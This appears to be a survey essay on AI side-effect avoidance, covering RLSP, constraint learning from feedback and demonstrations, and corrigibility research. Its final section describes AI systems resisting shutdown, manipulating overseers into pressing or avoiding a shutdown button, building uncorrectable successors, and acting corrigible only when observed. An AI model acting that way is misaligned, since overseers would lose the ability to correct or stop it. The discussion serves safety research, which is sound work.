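The toy train tests whether a method can tell changes that people cause from changes that happen anyway. The train runs along a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. A robot penalized for any change breaks the train immediately, because a broken train stays in one place. RLSP puts no weight on the train's position, which changes by itself and so doesn't help explain the state the robot finds. It puts a negative weight on broken trains, so the robot walks around the track.

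The battery world tests the main weakness of relative reachability. The toy train now stops after ten steps unless someone puts in a new battery, and the supply of batteries is never replenished. Alice started with two batteries, and the robot finds one battery and a running train. The designer's reward includes both the train and the purple door in the easy version, but only the door in the hard version. Both penalties treat using the battery as a side effect, so a robot with either penalty lets the train stop in the hard version. The RLSP robot delivers the battery and then goes back to the door.

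RLSP succeeds there even though its inferred reward is partly wrong. It infers that Alice wants the train to run and that she doesn't want batteries. These preferences are hard to tell apart from the evidence, since either would lead her to put a battery in the train. The error is harmless as long as there is a train to use the battery, but in a house without a train, a robot with the same reward weights would have a reason to get rid of the batteries.

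In the apple world the specified reward is zero, so the robot has no instructions. It finds two apples in a basket that was empty when Alice started, infers that she wants apples in the basket, and keeps picking them. Neither penalty could make the robot do this, because a penalty can only discourage behaviour. But Shah and colleagues doubt that this is desirable, since a robot that infers tasks may carry them out instead of the task Alice gave it. Picking the apples is itself a kind of side effect if the method is supposed to learn only which side effects to avoid.

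RLSP fails in the world with the far-away vase. The vase is far from Alice's path to her goal, but it is on the robot's path to the purple door. RLSP gives it a weight of almost zero, and the robot breaks it. Alice could have broken the vase only by taking a long and unlikely route, so finding it intact is barely any evidence that she cares about it. In the invented example, if the route over the vase took 10 steps and the route that avoids it took 4, the intact vase would favour the hypothesis that she cares by only about 1.002 to 1.

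Relative reachability protects this vase because it does not depend on what Alice did. It and RLSP fail in different cases, which suggests using both. But a relative reachability penalty strong enough to protect the far-away vase could also bring back the problem with the batteries.

These results show that the inference can work, but not how often it would. Shah and colleagues designed the worlds to illustrate RLSP's properties, Alice was simulated, and the robot knew exactly how everything worked. They did not run RLSP on the worlds that Krakovna and colleagues had used to test relative reachability because, according to Shah, nobody has lived in those worlds and arranged them, so RLSP's central assumption is false there. He thinks a safety method should be able to use the fact that people have already arranged the real world, which those test worlds leave out.

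### When the robot is wrong about the past

A real robot will seldom know where Alice started or how long she has been acting. Shah and colleagues repeated their tests with a robot that considers every starting state equally likely, and most of the behaviour did not change. The weight on broken vases became less negative, because from many starting points Alice would never have come near the vase. The spurious preference for carpets almost disappeared, because in many of the pasts the robot now considered, Alice did not cross any carpet. In the apple world, the robot considered that the basket might have started with an apple or two in it, so it inferred that Alice was less interested in apples, but it still picked them. The robot still delivered the battery in both versions of the battery world.

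The robot even spared the far-away vase. Alice might have started at the purple door, and her shortest path from there to the black door would have broken the vase, so the intact vase now counts as evidence that she took care to avoid it. Shah and colleagues conclude that uncertainty about the starting state can improve the results. But the improvement is somewhat accidental. If Alice really started in the corner, the robot protects the vase only because it gives weight to walks she never took, and a robot with better records of her movements would break it.

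They also gave RLSP the wrong planning horizon, the number of steps for which Alice has been acting. Performance gets worse if the assumed horizon is too short, because one or two actions could have served many different goals, which leaves the robot unsure what Alice wants.

A robot that assumes too long a horizon still learns what not to do, because a vase that has survived for longer is stronger evidence of care. In the invented example, a robot that assumes three trips when there was only one would put the odds at 500 to 1 instead of 8 to 1, which is overconfident but errs toward caution. The robot does worse at learning what to do. If it believes Alice picked only two apples in 100 steps, it concludes that she can't have wanted them much. In the battery world, it has to suppose that she waited until the 98th step to put the battery in, which hardly any reward function would explain.

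This is the paper's best evidence for learning a single safety notion rather than everything Alice wants. The same error makes the robot infer the wrong goals but leaves most of the prohibitions intact. Shah and colleagues report that even in the bad cases RLSP performs no worse than the specified reward alone, though in the vase room a robot following only that reward breaks the vase. They also warn that this robustness may be specific to gridworlds. People make long plans, and a robot that sees the result of only part of a plan might infer the wrong reward.

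### What the state of the world cannot show

The far-away vase is one example of a wider limit. People can't affect quasars, so their state contains no information about what people want from them. Shah and colleagues give a more worrying example. People want the air to contain oxygen, but they didn't put it there, and it remains in spite of much of what they do, so RLSP would not infer that they want it. Shah adds that the algorithm might even conclude that people prefer more carbon dioxide, a point he credits to Daniel Filan. This limit matters little for a household robot, which can't change the atmosphere. It matters more for a system that can do things no person has ever been able to do, because people's past behaviour contains no evidence about whether they want those things done.

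Other errors come from a wrong model of how the world works. A robot that can tell a dusty vase from a clean one but doesn't know that dust settles by itself will conclude that Alice deliberately made her vase dusty. A robot with no model of how the world works could only preserve the patterns it sees. In Shah's example, such a robot sees that most cliffs have no warning signs and makes sure that nobody puts any up.

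Shah is not very worried about this requirement in the long run. He expects powerful systems to know facts about the world, such as how vases break and how dust settles, whatever values they have. If he is right, this part of the method should improve as systems become more capable. He is less sure about features. Without a sensible set of them, the observed state fits a degenerate reward that gives 1 point to that exact state and 0 to every other.

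But a robot can't learn how the world works from a single observation. Shah and Krasheninnikov expect that it would have to learn while acting, and would simulate the past more accurately as its model of the world improved. A robot that learns this way is least able to tell what to avoid when it first arrives. It might have to see something break before it could recognise an unbroken vase as evidence that people had been careful.

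RLSP also assumes that Alice was acting over a fixed period that ended when the robot was switched on, so it treats the state the robot finds as the end of her plan. If the robot arrives the day before she moves house, it may infer that she likes having her rooms full of boxes. Shah says there was no good reason for this assumption. The team took it from an existing method for learning from demonstrations, where it makes more sense, and did not notice the problem until the work was nearly finished. A model in which Alice carries on acting would fit the situation better.

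Recent work on tidying robots involves similar difficulties in more realistic settings, although it concerns where to put things, not which side effects to avoid. In *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025) had 72 people arrange household objects in pictures of places such as fridges and pantries, then tested whether programs could infer where each person would put new objects. Programs that used both earlier arrangements and the current one did better than programs that used only one of these. One person put the peanut butter on different shelves at different times, so a single look at the shelf would have made a loose habit seem like a firm preference. *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (2026) found that existing programs struggle when the partly arranged scene contains mistakes.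 Real homes contain many misplaced objects, and a robot that relies on the state of a home has to distinguish these from objects people put there on purpose.

### Many people and many tasks

RLSP assumes a single Alice whose preferences do not change, but billions of people have shaped the real world, and they want different things and change their minds. Shah and Krasheninnikov suggest that this variety might help separate what Alice wants to keep unchanged from her own tasks, which the robot could then ignore. People have different tasks but mostly agree that vases should not be broken, so data from many people, or from one person whose tasks change, might show which preferences are which.

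Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, tested a similar idea with a different kind of data. Their simulated users compared pairs of recorded behaviours. Each user had a personal goal, such as a preferred running speed, but all shared the same safety rules. Lin and Brown prove that if all the users dislike unsafe behaviour strongly enough, a single reward model trained on unlimited comparisons from all of them will rank every safe behaviour above every unsafe one, even though their goals differ.

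Unfortunately, the learned reward also includes people's goals. Lin and Brown added it to the reward for a new task, much as Shah and colleagues do, and averaged the results over six simulated environments. With equal weights, the system earned 82% of the task reward of a system that knew the true safety rules, and committed 5% as many violations as a system trained on the task alone. When the comparisons covered only safety, the figures were 104% and 1%. Mixing people's goals with their safety rules therefore made the system worse at the task and less safe.

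The results were also sensitive to the weight, and they got worse when one group of users supplied ten times as much data as the others. When the new task dominated the sum, the system did well at the task but was often unsafe, while a dominant learned reward made it safe on every task but good only at those that resembled the majority's goal. Lin and Brown avoid the sum by having their system learn a set of behaviours that users approve of and complete new tasks by switching between them. This gave 92–93% of the task reward with 2–3% of the violations, and the results barely changed when one group dominated the data.

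Their data contained far more information than the state of a room could. The comparisons were grouped by user, whereas a room doesn't show who left which mark on it. Even so, pooling everyone's preferences into one reward was not enough for the system to separate safety rules from goals. An algorithm that pooled the traces of many people in a shared building would probably have at least as much trouble.

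### What Shah claims for the method

Shah says designers want three things from an impact penalty. With RLSP, he gives up one of them, independence from human values, to do better at another, letting the system do what people want. He aims to prevent some bad outcomes and to learn more about people's preferences without giving them more work, but he does not claim that RLSP would prevent catastrophe. He argues that the state of the world is especially useful for this because it contains information about what not to do, which is hard to get from people in other ways.

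He also says that a system should not maximise the inferred preferences. The algorithm learns from what people achieved, including their mistakes. Without a good model of those mistakes, a system that pursues the inferred reward can't do better than people did, and it should mostly leave things as they are.

A commenter on Shah's essay about RLSP asked what would prevent catastrophe in a system that used it. Shah replied that, if he had to answer, RLSP would be one part of a system that follows human norms and so wouldn't do anything too extreme. But he acknowledged that RLSP solves none of the theoretical problems of building such a system, and that he couldn't explain how the idea leads to safe AI. He thought the main contribution was the observation that the state of the world contains information about human preferences, and that the algorithm showed a system can extract some of it.

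The commenter also asked how RLSP compares with recording many people for months or years and applying inverse reinforcement learning to the recordings, and suggested that RLSP might take less work, since a robot can consider a longer past without anyone recording it. Shah expected the recordings to work better because they contain far more data, and because small errors in RLSP's model of the world or in its features can cause large errors in the reward it infers.

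## The case for learning limits from feedback and safe demonstrations

A robot can also ask Alice what it may change, or watch her work, and use this information only to learn what to avoid. Her instructions still define the task.

In the simplest version, designers fix the form of an impact penalty and people supply the weights:

penalty = w₁ · (change in feature 1) + w₂ · (change in feature 2) + …

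Relative reachability treated the vase and the battery alike. Separate weights solve that problem if the robot can find out what they should be.

Suppose the robot starts with a weight of 10 on each of three features and describes its plans to Alice before acting. No weight can be negative, so if she approves a plan, the robot sets the weight of every feature the plan changes to zero. If she refuses, at least one of those features must have a positive weight.

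| Plan | What would change | Alice's answer | Battery weight | Vase weight | Chair weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Start) | | | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Put a battery in the train | Battery | Yes | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Do so by the short route | Battery, vase | No | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Do so after moving a chair | Battery, chair | Yes | 0 | 10 | 0 |

After three answers, the robot will use a battery to gain 2 points but won't break the vase for the same gain, because that would leave it 8 points worse off. If Alice had answered only the second question, the robot couldn't have told whether she objected to losing the battery or the vase.

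Her refusal shows that the vase's weight is above zero, but the designers supplied the figure of 10. The formula also treats all batteries alike, so her approval of using one counts as approval of using the last one in the house.

### Asking which things may change

Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, use permissions instead of weights, so nobody has to decide how large each weight should be. Each feature is changeable, locked or unknown, and the robot treats unknown features as locked until the user says otherwise. The vase is safe even if nobody has mentioned it, provided the robot has a feature for it.

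In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch on the far side of a room. The fastest route dirties a carpet. Two slower routes each involve moving a box and opening a door, and a still slower one only requires opening the door. Asking about every object would be tedious, so the robot first works out which answers could affect its plans. It plans as if it could change anything, and the best plan crosses the carpet. It then treats the carpet as locked, meaning that it can't change it, and plans again. This time the best plan moves a box and opens the door. Repeating this gives four features worth asking about. A third box and another door aren't in any of the best plans, so the robot doesn't ask about them. The four features have 16 combinations of locked and free, but a shortcut lets the robot skip 11 of them.

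Zhang and colleagues let the robot interrupt the user once to ask about a limited number of features. It picks the question with the smallest worst-case regret, which is the most it could lose by not having asked something else. Suppose it can ask about one feature and already knows a permitted route worth 3 points. The carpet route is worth 10 and the door route 5. If it asks about the carpet when Alice would have allowed only the door, it loses 2 points. If it asks about the door when she would have allowed only the carpet, it loses 7. It therefore asks about the carpet, and needs no estimate of how likely she is to agree. In simulated navigation, their method was faster than a more exhaustive search and found better questions than the best known heuristic.

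Sometimes the robot has no permitted route at first. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020), the robot asks the user about one feature at a time until it finds a safe route or can tell the user that none exists. It starts with a probability that each feature is free to change, and tries to ask as few questions as possible.

In one of their examples, two routes share a feature, say a door that the user will let the robot open with probability 0.5. One route also involves moving a box and the other a rug, and she will allow each with probability 0.6. A robot that pursues whichever route is most likely to be safe, and first asks about whatever she is most likely to allow on it, asks 2.24 questions on average. Asking about the door first lowers the average to 1.7, because half the time the answer rules out both routes. Finding the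 best order is intractable in larger problems, but their approximate method came close to it in tests with much less computation.

Both methods assume that the robot knows exactly how its actions change each feature. They also treat each permission as unconditional, although Zhang and colleagues note in their first paper that a user might allow interior doors to stay open only while the exterior doors are closed. A robot that has to learn such conditions has many more possible questions to ask.

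### Ranking the task above its side effects

A robot that treats everything unknown as locked may fail to do its job. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) considers a robot that has to push a box and may dirty a rug because its model leaves the rug out. The robot learns a penalty for side effects from user feedback but still gives the task priority. It works out the best it could do at the task, then considers only plans that fall short of that by no more than an allowed amount, called the slack. From these it chooses the plan with the fewest side effects.

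If the direct path takes 10 steps and the path around the rug takes 12, a robot with a slack of 3 steps goes around. Designers may find it easier to choose a slack than a weight such as λ, because they can express the slack in steps or minutes. But with a slack of 1, the robot pushes the box over the rug however valuable the rug is. A constraint would limit the damage whatever the delay, but the slack limits only the delay.

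### Choosing the kind of feedback

In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, Anand and Saisubramanian (2024) let a robot choose between several kinds of human feedback. It can ask a person to approve actions, rank two of them, demonstrate a safe one, or watch it work and correct it. Approvals and corrections can include how bad the side effect is. The robot can also track where the person is looking.

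Their penalty comes from a classifier rather than a weighted sum. The classifier uses a few chosen features to label each action as harmless, mildly harmful or severely harmful, and these labels carry penalties of 0, 5 and 10. In their version of the vase room, the features are whether a vase is present and whether the floor is carpeted. Breaking a vase on carpet is mildly harmful, and breaking one on a hard floor is severely harmful. A weighted sum with one fixed weight per vase could not make that distinction.

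The robot groups situations with similar features and asks more questions about the groups where earlier answers contradicted its predictions. It then scores each kind of feedback by how likely the person is to give it, how much effort it takes, and how closely the robot's predictions matched earlier feedback of that kind. It adds a bonus to the score for kinds it has rarely tried.

Corrections alone reduced side effects with the least feedback, while approvals alone needed many more samples. One reason may be that the robot learns more from each correction, since it treats every action except the one the person chose as unacceptable. This can also make it too strict. If Alice steers it to the left of a vase, it will conclude that going right is forbidden, though she might have been just as happy with that.

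Combining kinds of feedback usually helped, but the best order varied. Comparing the robot's actions with demonstrations worked better before corrections in a box-pushing world and after them in the vase room. A robot that chose adaptively among the kinds of feedback did about as well as the alternatives or better in all four simulated worlds. In the city navigation world, safer behaviour made the adaptive robot slower, but only about as slow as a robot that knew the true penalties. Its average cost of finishing the task was 49.2, compared with 51.4 for that robot and 36.1 for one that ignored side effects.

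Most of the feedback in the tests came from a simulated person who was always right, although an Atari game used recorded human play and gaze. Anand and Saisubramanian have not yet run a user study, so their results show which feedback is informative when it is correct, but not how well people would give it.

### A penalty learned without people

Turner and colleagues' penalty in SafeLife also had a learned part, the network behind its auxiliary reward. But that network learned only from random exploration, and nobody labelled any change as good or bad.

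The network's training did not depend on what anyone wanted, so the network would have been the same if people had wanted the green patterns destroyed. The SafeLife results are therefore evidence for the written definition, because the data only supply a convenient goal for the formula to use. Alice's approval of the battery could not affect such a penalty, but it does change what the robot will do under the methods above.

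### Limits inferred from what an expert declined

Some limits are hard to state. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of merging onto a motorway. A driver can leave a smaller gap in slow, heavy traffic but needs a larger one at high speed in bad weather. Few drivers could write down the rule they follow, but their driving shows it.

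Inverse constraint learning infers such limits from demonstrations by people who kept to them. The algorithm is given the reward function and looks for higher-reward actions that the demonstrators avoided. If Alice gives up 2 points of reward to take a detour, something on the direct route was presumably off limits.

Liu and colleagues explain that researchers assume a known reward because many combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same behaviour. Without that assumption, they couldn't rule out that Alice simply likes the detour. But even if they know the reward, they can't tell from the detour whether the vase, the floor beneath it or the whole corridor was off limits.

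Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, treat the search for the constraint as a game between two players. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, and π_E is the expert's policy. J(π, r) is the total reward that a policy earns on average, and J(π, c) is its total cost under a candidate constraint c. The players take turns:

Policy player: choose π to maximise J(π, r), subject to J(π, c) ≤ J(π_E, c)

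Constraint player: choose c to maximise J(π, c) − J(π_E, c)

The policy player finds the highest-reward behaviour that is at least as safe as the expert's under the current constraint. The constraint player then finds the constraint that best separates this behaviour from the expert's. To keep the constraint from swinging back and forth, the constraint player considers all the policies found so far, not just the latest.

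Suppose Alice's room has three routes to the door. One takes 4 steps and breaks a vase, one takes 5 steps and crosses a rug, and one takes 6 steps through the kitchen. Alice crosses the rug. With no constraint, the policy player takes the 4-step route, and the constraint player responds by adding a constraint against breaking vases. The policy player then takes the shortest remaining route, which crosses the rug as Alice did, so the game can stop.

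Kim and colleagues prove that after enough rounds, at least one of the constraints found along the way leads to a policy that earns as much reward as the expert and violates the true constraint no more than the expert did, apart from an error that shrinks towards zero. This guarantee covers only behaviour on the demonstrated task. The learner may not have found the true constraint, because two constraints that differ only where the expert never went fit the data equally well.

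The totals in the game are also averages, so a policy can exceed the limit in some runs if it stays below the limit in others. Liu and colleagues call this a soft constraint. It suits costs that add up, such as wear on a motor, better than damage to a vase that Alice can't replace.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on a simulated four-legged robot called an ant. The hidden constraint was a speed limit in one test and a boundary on the robot's position in another. The learner recovered both, but the researchers had restricted its search to simple limits on the relevant quantity, speed or position. When they added random noise to the expert's actions, the learner no longer recovered the exact limits, but its policies were still as safe as the noisy expert's and earned more reward.

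### Why several tasks help

Learners often forbid too much. In the three-route room, the game stopped before the constraint player forbade the kitchen, but many algorithms keep some randomness in their policies, so the robot will occasionally take the kitchen route. Alice never did, so the constraint player can separate the robot's policy further from hers by forbidding the kitchen. The resulting constraint fits her behaviour perfectly but prevents the robot from cooking.

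A second task can correct this. If Alice also demonstrates making tea, she has to enter the kitchen, which rules out a constraint against entering it. She avoids the vase in both tasks, so a constraint against breaking it is still consistent with her behaviour. Kim and colleagues extend the game to multiple tasks, with one policy player for each task and a single constraint that all of them must obey. The constraint player may consider only constraints that the expert satisfies in every task.

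They tested this in a maze with ten tasks, each with a different goal in the rightmost column. The simulated ant could walk through the walls but incurred a cost for every step it spent inside one. The learner had to work out where the walls were from the paths of experts that avoided them. The published maps divide the maze into 100 squares, 64 of them open. Counting the squares on those maps gives the following errors:

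| How the learner used the demonstrations | Open squares wrongly marked as wall | Walls missed |
|---|---|---|
| One task | 15 | 0 |
| Ten tasks learned separately, then averaged | 16 | 0 |
| Ten tasks learned separately, keeping every wall found | 33 | 0 |
| Ten tasks learned together | 0 | 0 |

The map from one task blocked seven of the ten goals. Averaging ten separate maps didn't help, because a square that only one expert needed to cross looks forbidden in the other nine tasks. When the tasks share one constraint, one expert crossing a square shows that it is open.

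The zeros in the last row depend on the threshold the researchers used to count a square as a wall, and the researchers describe the recovery as approximate. The experts were algorithms that already knew where the walls were, and the learner saw demonstrations for all ten goals. The test shows that using several tasks can separate a shared limit from behavior specific to one task, but not how the learner would perform on a goal without demonstrations.

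For new tasks, Kim and colleagues show that to identify the constraint exactly, the learner would need as many different optimal experts as there are combinations of states and actions, each held back by the constraint. In a room with 100 states and five actions, that is 500 experts.

The weaker result is more practical. If new tasks come from the same distribution as the demonstrated ones, a learner that has seen enough of them can expect to be about as safe and successful as the experts on average. The number of tasks it needs, K, grows like this:

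K ∝ log(number of candidate constraints / δ) · T² / ε²

T is the length of a task, ε is the allowed error, and δ is the allowed chance that the estimate is off by more than ε. Squaring the number of candidate constraints roughly doubles the first factor, so a learner can consider a very large number of them. Halving the allowed error takes four times as many tasks.

Another way to avoid guessing is to treat everything outside the demonstrations as unsafe. Kim and colleagues describe a method by Lindner and others that does this by mixing behaviours that experts have shown to be safe. The method works without a known reward, but Kim and colleagues argue that a system limited to replaying such behaviour can be very bad at a new task.

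### Learning without unsafe examples

Many of these methods learn by trial and error, and may violate the limit many times before they find it. This doesn't matter in a simulation, but Alice's robot would be of little use to her if it had to break vases while learning to avoid them. A method can learn from recordings instead, but ICSDICE, the main existing method of this type, needs recordings of possibly unsafe behaviour in addition to expert demonstrations.

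*Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) replaces recordings of unsafe behaviour with simulated examples. Its system uses safe demonstrations to learn a local model of how actions change the world. It then makes small random changes to the expert's actions in this model, and treats the variations that would have received a higher reward than the expert did as examples of forbidden behaviour.

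If the expert's plan was the best one within the limits, any variation that earns more reward must break a limit. Otherwise, the expert's plan would not have been the best. In the three-route room, the system would generate a route where Alice cuts across the vase, find that it saves a step, and infer that she wasn't allowed to take it.

The system also uses the demonstrations directly. It treats a demonstration as evidence of a nearby limit only if a small change to the expert's action would have increased the reward.

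In four simulated mazes, Zhang, Chou and Chiu measured how well the learned forbidden areas overlapped with the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match. Their method averaged 0.707, while ICSDICE averaged 0.425 despite having more data. For every method, they marked the highest-scoring 15% of the map as forbidden. The comparison therefore shows whether a method puts the obstacles in the right place, but not whether it would forbid too much if its threshold were not fixed in advance.

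A planner using the learned maps spent 4–9% of its time in forbidden areas, compared with 14–21% with ICSDICE. A planner with the true map spent up to 6% of its time there because it clipped corners. In five harder tests with simulated robots, the new method had 34.6% to 96.8% fewer violations than ICSDICE, though it earned less reward in three of them.

The proof requires an expert who makes no mistakes and a correct model of the world, and Zhang, Chou and Chiu say they do not expect either to hold exactly. For example, if Alice walks around an empty patch of floor out of habit, the system will generate the faster path across it and mark the floor as forbidden.

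People often fall short of the best permitted plan, so tests with human demonstrators are important. For *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) collected 40 safe demonstrations for each of four simulated tasks from people using a keyboard. Their method, SafeQIL, estimates how closely each state resembles those in the demonstrations, rather than inferring an explicit constraint. In unfamiliar states, it replaces the task reward with a penalty and discourages reward estimates above what the system would get from the most similar demonstrated state.

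| Task | Safety cost without limits | Safety cost with SafeQIL | Reward without limits | Reward with SafeQIL | Human reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching goals | 49.2 | 34.2 | 27.5 | 5.3 | 11.4 |
| Circling within a boundary | 392.2 | 29.3 | 58.8 | 27.1 | 24.3 |
| Pressing buttons | 299.3 | 70.1 | 19.5 | −3.8 | 14.1 |
| Pushing an object | 245.4 | 57.2 | 1.5 | −0.6 | 7.5 |

SafeQIL reduced the safety cost by 30–92%, but the human demonstrators had no safety cost. Its reward was negative on the last two tasks. Much of the added safety therefore came from a system that was no longer doing the task. SafeQIL also learns partly by acting, so it can cause damage during training even though its demonstrations are safe.

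VICRL, an earlier method that infers an explicit constraint, had mixed results on the same demonstrations. On the circling task, its safety cost was only 5.5, with about the same reward as SafeQIL. On the goal-reaching task, its cost was 63.0, higher than that of the system trained without limits. These results are much weaker than Kim and colleagues' maze results. The tasks and methods differ, so the human demonstrations may not be the reason, but the demonstrations do fit the central assumption poorly. In the goal-reaching task, people got less than half as much reward as the system without limits. Some of the high-reward actions they didn't take were probably unsafe, but others may just have been hard to perform with a keyboard.

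### Why a limit may be easier to learn than a reward

Supporters of this approach argue that people expect much the same restraint whatever task they ask for. Kim and colleagues compare a household robot to a friend in the kitchen. You would be surprised if the friend broke your plates, whether they were making toast or washing up.

If this is right, the robot has less to learn. Suppose a household has ten jobs and the robot measures six features. To learn a separate reward for each job, the robot would have to learn 60 weights. If people can state the rewards and the limits are the same for every job, it has to learn only six permissions. Whatever it learns about plates while making toast then also applies to washing up.

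It may need even fewer, because a limit matters only where crossing it would be useful to the system. Zhang, Durfee and Singh's robot could ignore the third box because moving it never helped. Kim and colleagues similarly consider exact identification too strong a goal. A system can be safe without learning the cost of every action in every state, as long as it learns the costs in the states its tasks will take it to.

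Mistakes about limits can also be less harmful than mistakes about goals. A robot that wrongly believes a door is off limits takes a longer route or reports that it can't do the job, and the user can then correct it. This advantage depends on treating unknown features as off limits, as Zhang, Durfee and Singh do. Anand and Saisubramanian's method instead starts with a penalty of zero and increases it with feedback, so the robot may break something before anyone objects.

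The argument also assumes that people can state the reward for each task. Kim and colleagues could state it because their tasks were to move forward or reach a point in a maze. For a job like childcare, stating the reward may be as hard as stating the limits. If the stated reward leaves out something the expert was pursuing, the learner will treat that pursuit as evidence of a limit. For example, if Alice takes a longer route to enjoy the view from a window, the learner may conclude that the direct route is forbidden.

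There is less evidence that limits are the same for different people. The experts in Kim and colleagues' tests shared a constraint, and Lin and Brown's simulated users shared safety rules, because the researchers gave them the same ones. Papadopoulos and Vouros describe a method that allows for disagreement, multi-modal inverse constrained reinforcement learning, which treats the demonstrations as a mixture from experts with different limits. With that method, a robot could learn that one member of a household lets it move the furniture and another doesn't, but someone would still have to decide whose limit applies when both are at home.

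## The case for training a system to be corrigible

If a robot has learned a wrong limit, Alice can still retrain it or turn it off, provided it lets her. Some researchers therefore want above all to teach a system corrigibility, the disposition to let people correct it or shut it down and not to manipulate them. If a system were corrigible, people could find and fix mistakes in everything else it had learned.

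*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) explains why capable systems won't be corrigible by default. A system can achieve almost any goal more easily if it stays on and keeps that goal. This is true even if the system knows its designers meant to give it a different one.

Soares and colleagues study shutdown as a small, exact version of the problem. The designers have a first attempt at the system's goal, written U_N, which may be flawed. They also have a second function, U_S, which rewards shutting down safely. They want to combine the two so that the system meets five requirements:

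1. It shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or get someone else to.
4. It builds other systems only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues U_N.

The third requirement is there because people press the button when something alarming happens, so a system with an incentive to be shut down could do something harmful to make them press it.

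Soares and colleagues want a system that has no reason to deceive people. They reject simply adding penalties for deceiving people or blocking the shutdown button, because a system with a reason to deceive would search for ways to mislead people that the penalty's definition of deception missed.

### Utility indifference

The simplest combination scores the system by U_N if nobody presses the button and by U_S if somebody does. If a robot expects 10 points from carrying on and 3 from shutting down, it will give up some points to keep Alice from pressing the button. If it expects 15 points from shutting down instead, it will try to make her press it. Designers could set the two values equal at the start, but the first setback or stroke of luck would make them unequal.

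Utility indifference, a technique due to Armstrong, restores the balance for every action a that the system might take before the button is pressed or left alone:

U = U_N, if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + f(a), if somebody presses it

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

E is the expected value. In the first case above, f is 10 − 3 = 7, so both outcomes are worth 10. Soares and colleagues prove that this system shuts down when someone presses the button, and that before then it acts exactly like a system that pursues U_N and believes nobody will press it.

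That belief causes two failures. In the first, the system earns 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so its expected score is 5 if it only watches. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the expected score without a press would be 10, and f would raise the value of a press to 10 as well. The system therefore builds the arm, which violates the third requirement. A system that couldn't reach its own button might instead commit to doing damage whenever it had bad luck, so that people would press the button.

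The second failure concerns the fourth requirement. Suppose the system is writing software for construction machinery, and making the machines obey the shutdown button would take slightly longer. Because the system plans as if nobody will press the button, it won't spend the extra time. Even if U_S assigns very low utility to unstoppable machines, f offsets the loss.

Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical events might fix the first failure, but expected the second to be harder to fix. They also assumed that someone could write U_S, an assumption they called unrealistic. For example, if a system is halfway through constructing a building, stopping every crane at once could endanger people nearby. None of the formulas they examined met all five requirements.

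### Christiano's basin of attraction

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argues that designers don't need to define corrigibility perfectly, because a roughly corrigible system will help them improve the definition. *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* contrasts this with ambitious value learning. A system that has learned a distorted version of someone's values will prefer to build successors with the same distortion, and each generation may introduce further errors. A corrigible system instead prefers successors that share its overseer's actual preferences. Even if it knows those preferences only approximately, it knows that the overseer would want the approximation to improve.

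Christiano compares the range of acceptable starting points to a basin of attraction, a region from which everything moves towards the same place. If a corrigible robot wrongly thought Alice wanted her vases moved, it would tell her about the plan and accept her answer, whereas a robot that simply valued moving vases would have a reason to avoid the conversation.

Max Harms has proposed a stricter version, called CAST, in which corrigibility is the system's only goal. The system aims to empower the person it serves and not to manipulate them. It has no separate task goal to protect from correction, and Harms expects an almost corrigible system to help its developers make it more corrigible.

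The argument works best for errors about what the overseer wants and is weaker for errors in the system's disposition to accept correction. If a robot accepts correction about everything except vases, that disposition won't lead it to fix the exception.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that such errors would shrink. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, which reproduces supplementary material from his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls corrigibility "anti-natural". For example, a system that wants as many titanium cubes as possible will want to keep that goal, because there will be fewer cubes if somebody changes it. This is true even if the system doesn't care about its survival or its goals for their own sake.

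Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the skills that make a system useful make this worse. Solving a hard problem means finding plans nobody anticipated and getting around obstacles, including safeguards that slow the work down. They expect developers who push for both great capability and great corrigibility to lose at least one. They also expect training to produce brittle proxies for corrigibility, which look right in tests but diverge from it later. For example, a robot might learn to accept correction only when it expects Alice to notice a refusal, and so behave exactly like a corrigible robot in her presence.

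Gillen (2025), in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, compares repeatedly testing and repairing AI systems to testing a new kind of cargo ship on a lake. The builders will soon fix the leaks they can see, but they can't learn from these tests how the hull will hold up in an ocean storm after ten years of wear. They need a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake to predict that, and Gillen thinks AI researchers lack an equivalent.

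Suppose a system has 100 faults, of which tests can reveal 80, and each round of repair removes half of the visible faults that remain. After five rounds, the test results look excellent because only 2 or 3 visible faults are left, but the 20 faults that tests can't reveal are still there. Gillen adds that retraining on a fault may only teach the system to pass the test, which hides the fault without removing its cause. A cooperative system would report the faults it knew about, but, like its developers, it could only guess how it would behave after much more learning and reflection.

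One reply is that these objections concern a kind of system nobody needs to build. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* accepts the concern for systems that pursue long-term goals as hard as possible. But it favors systems that follow instructions safely, and considers the concern less serious for those of intermediate capability, which could help with safety research. This narrows the disagreement but leaves open what happens when the systems become more capable.

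*Simplifying Corrigibility* replies that only one part of corrigibility, accepting shutdown, is anti-natural, in that it conflicts with pursuing a goal. Caution doesn't conflict with it, because a system can prefer reversible outcomes close to the starting state just as it can prefer any other outcome. On this view, designers could use an impact penalty to make the system cautious and train it separately to accept shutdown.

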